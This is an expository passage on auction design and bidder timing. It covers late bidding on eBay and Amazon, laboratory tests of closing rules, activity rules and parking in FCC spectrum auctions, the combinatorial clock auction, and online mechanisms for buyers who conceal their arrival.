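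Experts have a further reason to wait. Suppose a genuine vase is worth 100 to a collector and 90 to a dealer. A fake is worth nothing to either, and only the dealer can tell the difference. One vase in three is genuine, and bidding starts at 20. If the dealer bids early, the collector realises that the vase is genuine and outbids the dealer. If the dealer waits until the last second, the collector has to decide without this information. By bidding 100 on every vase, the collector would gain 24 on average from the genuine ones and lose 20 on each fake, for an average loss of about 5. The collector therefore stays out, and the dealer gets the genuine vases for 20.

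Roth and Ockenfels's data fit this account. On eBay, 59% of antiques auctions had a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of computer auctions, where retail prices were easy to look up. (The paper's conclusion reverses these two categories by mistake.) On Amazon, the figure was about 3% for both. About a tenth of the survey respondents, mostly experienced antiques buyers, said they bid late to avoid sharing what they knew.

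Amazon's rule defeats all these tactics because a late bid that arrives gives everyone else at least ten more minutes to respond. A bidder who waits still risks missing the deadline but gains no advantage by waiting.

### The closing rule in the laboratory

People chose which site to use, and eBay was much larger, so some of the difference may have come from the bidders or the goods. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, ruled this out by assigning people to closing rules at random. Two bidders competed in each auction, each with a value drawn at random between 6 and 10 dollars. They could bid in early rounds until a round passed without a bid, and then had one last chance to bid.

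Under the Amazon rule, a successful last bid reopened the early rounds. In one version of the eBay rule, a last bid failed 20% of the time, and in the other it always arrived. A fourth group made a single sealed bid. The analysis used each participant's first 18 auctions.

At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under each of the three rules that allowed late bidding. By the eighteenth auction, the share had fallen to about 10% under the Amazon rule, but had risen to 50% under the eBay rule with a risk of failure and to 80% under the eBay rule without that risk.

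Two bidders who both wait in order to keep the price down profit only when one of their bids gets lost, so the eBay version in which late bids always arrive should have removed this motive. But a buyer who waits in order to surprise a rival who bids in small steps gains more in that version. Late bidding increased there, which suggests that surprise was the more important motive.

Late bidding also made early prices less informative. Among experienced bidders, the price at the end of the early rounds was more than 90% of the final price under the Amazon rule, about 70% under the eBay rule with risk, and less than 50% under the eBay rule without risk.

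The Amazon rule produced slightly more revenue than the others and gave the object to the higher-value bidder slightly more often. Sealed bidding did worst on both measures, even though it was closest to the auction that Vickrey recommended. Inexperienced people bid well below their values in the sealed auction and couldn't find out that they had bid too little until they had lost, whereas they could correct the mistake in an auction with several rounds.

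In the last nine auctions under the eBay rule, the higher-value bidder won 98% of the time when late bids could not be lost and 88% when they could. Median revenue was $6.73 and $6.62, respectively. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying the revenue results directly to the internet, where there may be more bidders and fewer lost bids. The experiment also left out the dealer's problem, since all bidders knew their own value. Experts prefer auctions with a fixed close, so an antiques seller who chose automatic extensions might lose the bidders who could recognise a valuable piece.

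### Activity rules in spectrum auctions

Governments that sell radio licences have a stronger reason to discourage waiting. A telephone company may want a licence for New York only if it can also get one for Washington, and it has to judge from other companies' bids what the two will cost. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has therefore sold many licences at once over a series of rounds since 1994. If every company waited until the last round to bid, companies would learn nothing from the earlier rounds, and the auction would in effect be a sealed-bid auction.

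An activity rule prevents this by making a bidder's later options depend on its earlier bids. In the usual version, each licence carries a number of points that roughly reflects its size. *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2014) gives the example of 100 points for a New York licence and 25 for a Washington one. Suppose a company enters with 125 points, enough to bid on both, and the rule takes away any points it doesn't use. If it bids only on Washington in the first round, it keeps 25 points and can't bid on New York later.

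A company can get round this rule by parking, which means bidding on licences it doesn't want in order to keep its points. For example, a company that wants New York can hide this by first bidding on four other licences worth 25 points each. If rivals outbid it on all four, it can move to New York later with all 100 points. If they don't, it could be left with a licence it never wanted.

Points can also stop honest bidders from bidding on the licence they prefer. Suppose a company wants just one licence and values New York at 100 million dollars and Washington at 50 million. New York's price is 60 million and Washington's is 5 million, so Washington offers the larger gain, 45 million instead of 40 million. The company bids on Washington and loses 75 of its 100 points. When Washington's price then rises to 30 million, the company prefers New York but no longer has enough points to bid on it.

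Points rules are one reason why similar licences can sell at very different prices, because they make it awkward to move between licences of different sizes. To exchange three small licences for one large one, for example, a company may need rivals to outbid it on all three at the same time. Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, describe a 2006 FCC auction in which SpectrumCo, a group of cable companies that they had advised, paid less than 2.4 billion dollars for nearly nationwide coverage. At the prices per unit that the large established companies paid, it would have cost more than 3.5 billion. Most early bidding was on large licences, and SpectrumCo moved to the smaller ones before its main rivals did. Bulow and colleagues attribute much of the price difference to limited budgets and to SpectrumCo's early forecast of the final prices.

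### Consistency instead of points

An alternative rule asks only that a bidder's choices be consistent with each other. Suppose a company chooses package $x$ at prices $p$ and later switches to package $y$ at prices $p'$. If $v$ is the company's value for a package, these choices make sense only if

$$v(x)-p\cdot x\ \ge\ v(y)-p\cdot y \quad\text{and}\quad v(y)-p'\cdot y\ \ge\ v(x)-p'\cdot x .$$

Adding the two inequalities removes the unknown values and leaves

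$$(p'-p)\cdot y\ \le\ (p'-p)\cdot x .$$

The company may therefore switch only if the price of the package it is leaving has risen by at least as much as the price of the one it is moving to. In the example, Washington's price rose by 25 and New York's stayed the same, so the company can switch to New York. If New York's price had risen by 10 and Washington's had stayed at 5, the rule would block the switch, because a company that preferred Washington before would have even more reason to now. The company can still park, but it can return to New York only if the prices of the parked licences have risen enough.

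Testing bids for consistency between pairs of rounds can leave a bidder with no legal bid except to quit. Ausubel and Baranov propose testing the whole history of bids instead, and prove that this always permits honest bidding and never leaves a bidder with quitting as the only option.

Budgets can still make honest bidders look inconsistent. Suppose the same company can spend only 60 million. At prices of 60 for New York and 20 for Washington, it chooses New York, where it gains 40 instead of 30. When the prices rise to 65 and 28, the company still prefers New York but can no longer afford it, and the rule doesn't let it switch to Washington because Washington's price has risen more. Ausubel and Baranov suggest relaxing the rule to allow for budgets.

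Points remain in use despite their faults. Ausubel and Baranov (2020), in *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, find that points work well when the goods are identical and reasonably well when they are substitutes. But when bidders want particular combinations of goods, points can be too weak and too strict at the same time.

### Final bids that affect only the rivals

The combinatorial clock auction, which many countries have used to sell spectrum, is designed to let bidders learn gradually and still bid honestly. The seller raises prices in a clock phase, and bidders say how much they want at each price. Once demand no longer exceeds supply, they submit final sealed bids for packages. The seller then finds the allocation with the highest total bid and charges each winner what its presence costs the others, as in a Vickrey auction. An activity rule keeps the final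 bids consistent with bidders' choices in the clock phase.

Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that this rule can make the final bids irrelevant to the people who submit them. Let $p^*$ be the last clock price and $x_i^*$ the amount that bidder $i$ wanted at that price. The rule requires the final bid $b_i$ for any other amount $x_i$ to satisfy

$$b_i(x_i)-p^*x_i\ \le\ b_i(x_i^*)-p^*x_i^* .$$

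If the clock phase sold everything, the amounts $x_i^*$ add up to the whole supply, so no other allocation can use more. Summing the inequality over all bidders then shows that no other allocation has a higher total bid. The clock phase therefore determines who gets what, and each bidder's payment depends only on the others' bids.

Suppose two companies divide one unit of spectrum, and each values an additional bit at $2-x$ when it already has $x$. If both bid honestly in the clock phase, the price stops at 1.5 and each gets half. Company A then pays B's final bid for the whole unit minus B's final bid for half. B's clock bids were 1 for the whole and 0.75 for half. If B leaves them unchanged, A pays 0.25. If B raises its bid for the whole to 1.375, the highest the rule allows, A pays 0.625, which is what the other half is worth to B. B gets the same spectrum and pays the same amount either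 way.

If A expects B to leave its bids unchanged, A can raise its profit from 0.625 to 0.667 by exaggerating its demand in the clock phase and taking two thirds of the unit. But A then wins some spectrum that B values more. Honest bidding by both companies is an equilibrium, but it requires each to choose the right final bid with no incentive to do so.

A company that wants to hurt its rival can also exaggerate its own demand in the clock phase, which lets it submit higher final bids and raise the rival's payment. The rival's best response is to ask for less. Levin and Skrzypacz write that bidders in at least one large auction appear to have tried to raise each other's payments this way. So the activity rule makes companies bid early but doesn't ensure those bids are honest.

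The original proposal for the combinatorial clock auction relied on consistency, but Ausubel and Cramton (2011) note in *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction* that the auctions held in practice had mostly or entirely used points. Ireland, Australia and Canada later combined the two. The FCC still uses points. Under its Auction 113 rules, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) describes them, bidders initially had to be active on 95% of their eligibility in each round or lose some of it. The FCC approved 17 bidders for that auction and scheduled bidding to begin on June 2, 2026. In its 2022 auction of 2.5 GHz licences, the FCC let bidders submit bids above their current eligibility, up to a limit such as 120% of it.

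### Buyers who hide when they arrive

Activity rules work on bidders who are already registered. A shop or website usually can't tell when a customer first became interested, so customers can wait unnoticed.

*Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) describes an ice-cream seller who can make one cone an hour and holds a second-price auction for each. Two buyers, who value a cone at 100 and 80, are present for both hours. A third, who values it at 60, comes only for the second hour. If everyone bids honestly on arrival, the first buyer wins the first cone for 80 and gains 20, and the second buyer wins the other cone for 60.

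The first buyer can do better by hiding for an hour. The second buyer then gets the first cone for free, and the first buyer wins the next one for 60, gaining 40. Each auction is truthful on its own, but the buyer can choose which one to enter and therefore which rivals to face. Waiting is risky, though. If the third buyer had valued a cone at 90, the first buyer would have gained only 10.

The seller can remove the temptation by changing the price and leaving the allocation alone. Each buyer reports an arrival time $a$, a departure time $d$ and a value $w$. The cone still goes to the highest bidder present who hasn't had one. But a winner now pays the lowest value that would have won a cone at any time during the reported stay:

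$$c(a,d)=\min\{w:\ \text{a buyer who reports } (a,d,w) \text{ wins}\}.$$

The first buyer would have needed 80 to win in the first hour but only 60 in the second, so the price is 60. The buyer gets the cone straight away and gains 40, the same as by waiting. The second buyer also pays 60.

The argument works for any monotone allocation rule, meaning one under which a winner would still have won with a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure. Under such a rule, a longer stay cannot raise the price. If it did, a buyer whose value lay between the short-stay price and the long-stay price would win by reporting the short stay and lose by reporting the long one, which monotonicity rules out.

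Suppose buyers can report only stays that fall within their true ones. Misreporting arrival or departure then never lowers the price. The reported value affects only whether the buyer gets the cone, not the price, so honesty is best for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005), in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, proved the converse, that truthful prices exist only if the allocation is monotone.

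The seller must be able to prevent false claims about departure. A buyer who values a cone at 100 but has to leave after the first hour should pay 80. If this buyer could claim to be staying for both hours, the price would be 60. The seller can require buyers to stay as long as they said they would, or can withhold the benefit until their stated departure time. A computing service, for example, can run a job at once and release the results at that time. Parkes shows that if buyers can freely overstate how long they will stay and are free not to take part, no truthful auction without lotteries can guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value.

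Buyers also have to accept not knowing the price when they get the cone. The first buyer's price of 60 depends on a rival who hasn't arrived yet, so the seller can't collect it until the first buyer departs.

### Proof that a buyer is still there

The revelation principle still holds when buyers can only hide their arrival, but it can fail if they can also claim to stay longer than they do. Parkes considers a seller who wants to serve only buyers who are present in both of two periods, when the item is worth 1 to every buyer.

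The seller can charge 3 in the first period and refund 2.01 to anyone who asks for it in the second. A buyer who stays pays 0.99 overall and accepts. A buyer who has to leave can't collect the refund, so they decline. A mechanism that takes only one report, on arrival, can't reproduce this outcome, because a buyer who was about to leave would claim to be staying and also pay 0.99.

The revelation principle holds again if buyers must send a message in every period to confirm that they are still present. Parkes calls these messages "heartbeats". A heartbeat contains no other information, but a buyer who has left can't send one, so it is hard evidence of presence.

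### What truthful timing costs the seller

Always serving the highest bidder present can leave later items unsold. Suppose a buyer who values a cone at 100 can wait, two others who value it at 99 and 98 must leave after the first hour, and nobody else arrives. The rule gives the first cone to the patient buyer, and nobody is left to take the second. Serving the buyer at 99 first and the patient buyer second would have produced a total value of 199 instead of 100.

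Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that this rule loses at most half the value of the best plan. If the best plan would have served a buyer whom the rule didn't, that buyer was present when the plan would have served them, so the rule must have given that cone to someone with at least as high a value. Each buyer whom the rule serves displaces at most one such buyer and may also be served by the best plan, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much as the rule's outcome.

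No truthful auction without lotteries can guarantee more than half. If buyers had to report their times and values honestly, a different rule could guarantee about 62%, but that rule isn't monotone, so no prices could make it truthful.

Revenue has no such guarantee. In the last example, the patient buyer could have won the second cone with any bid, so pays nothing. If the seller had known about everyone in advance and used Vickrey's pricing, the buyer at 99 would have paid 98. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no truthful auction without lotteries can guarantee a fixed share of that revenue, under a mild condition on how it treats buyers who can't wait. An auction with lotteries can guarantee a share that shrinks only slowly as the gap between the highest and lowest possible values grows.

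When a seller doesn't know what buyers will pay, buyers may also hold back to keep the seller from learning about demand. Suppose six buyers will come for a single item. The seller watches the first two bids, then sells to the next buyer who bids more than the higher of them, at a price equal to that higher bid. In Parkes's example, the first four buyers value the item at 6, 2, 4 and 8. If all are honest, the seller sets a price of 6 and the fourth buyer pays it. But if the first buyer can stay and waits until the third has bid, the seller sees only 2 and 4 and sets a price of 4. The first buyer then gets the item for 2 less than it is worth to them.

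The seller can prevent this by giving the early bidders a chance to buy. After the second bid, it sells to the higher bidder, if still present, at the lower bid. The first buyer then gets the item for 2 by arriving on time. The seller asks later buyers for 6 only if the first buyer has already left.

### Sellers who want the most revenue

A seller who knows how values are distributed can use buyers' patience to its advantage. In *Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers* (2016), Simon Board and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied a seller with a fixed stock and a deadline, where buyers arrive over time and can wait. At each date, the seller should serve the buyer with the highest value if that value exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff depends on the time and stock remaining but not on which buyers arrived earlier.

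Suppose a seller has one item and two periods. One buyer arrives in each, with a value uniform between 0 and 1, and everyone discounts the second period by a factor of 0.9. Selling to a buyer with value $v$ is worth only $2v-1$ to the seller, because it means charging higher-value buyers less. In the second period, the seller should therefore hold an auction with a minimum price of 0.5. In the first, the cutoff $x$ is the value at which selling now is worth as much as waiting one period for another buyer:

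$$2x-1=0.9\,x^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx0.76 .$$

A buyer who values the item at 0.76 could wait for the auction and expect to gain 0.147 in present value. The seller must offer this buyer the same gain in the first period, so the price is 0.61.

If buyers couldn't wait, the seller's best first-period price would still be 0.61. It would sell to 39% of early buyers instead of 24%, but earn 0.375 on average instead of 0.389. When buyers can wait, early buyers who decline the price return to compete in the auction, so the seller doesn't lose them. They gain nothing by concealing when they arrived, because the auction treats all buyers alike.

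This requires the seller to commit. If the item is still unsold after the first period, the seller knows that the early buyer values it at less than 0.76 and would like to lower that buyer's minimum price to 0.38. If early buyers expected this, more of them would wait.

In *Revenue-Maximizing Mechanisms with Strategic Customers and Unknown, Markovian Demand*, Alex Gershkov, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack (2018) model a seller who learns about future demand from past arrivals. Arriving early can then raise a buyer's own price. If a shop charges 60 after seeing one customer in the morning and 75 after seeing two, each customer would like to stay out of sight until the other has gone in. To prevent this, the shop must not raise a customer's own price because they came early, but it can still use what it learns from one customer to set the price for another.

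Buyers may also wait because they don't yet know how much they will want the product. *Progressive Participation*, by Dirk Bergemann and Philipp Strack, studies buyers whose values change over time and whose arrival the seller can't see. Suppose a pass is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 to a buyer, who will find out which next month. A seller who saw the buyer arrive could offer the pass for 60, now or never, and the buyer would accept.

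If the seller can't see arrivals, the buyer can wait a month and then pose as a newcomer if the pass turns out to be worth 80. At a price of 60, the buyer gains 10 on average by waiting and nothing by buying at once. The seller has to cut the price to 40 to sell to buyers as soon as they arrive. It could instead charge 80 and sell only to the half who later find that the pass is worth that much to them. Ignoring discounting, the seller earns an average of 40 per arriving buyer either way, a third less than if it could see arrivals. In Bergemann and Strack's optimal mechanism, some buyers also join at once, while others join at a later, random date.
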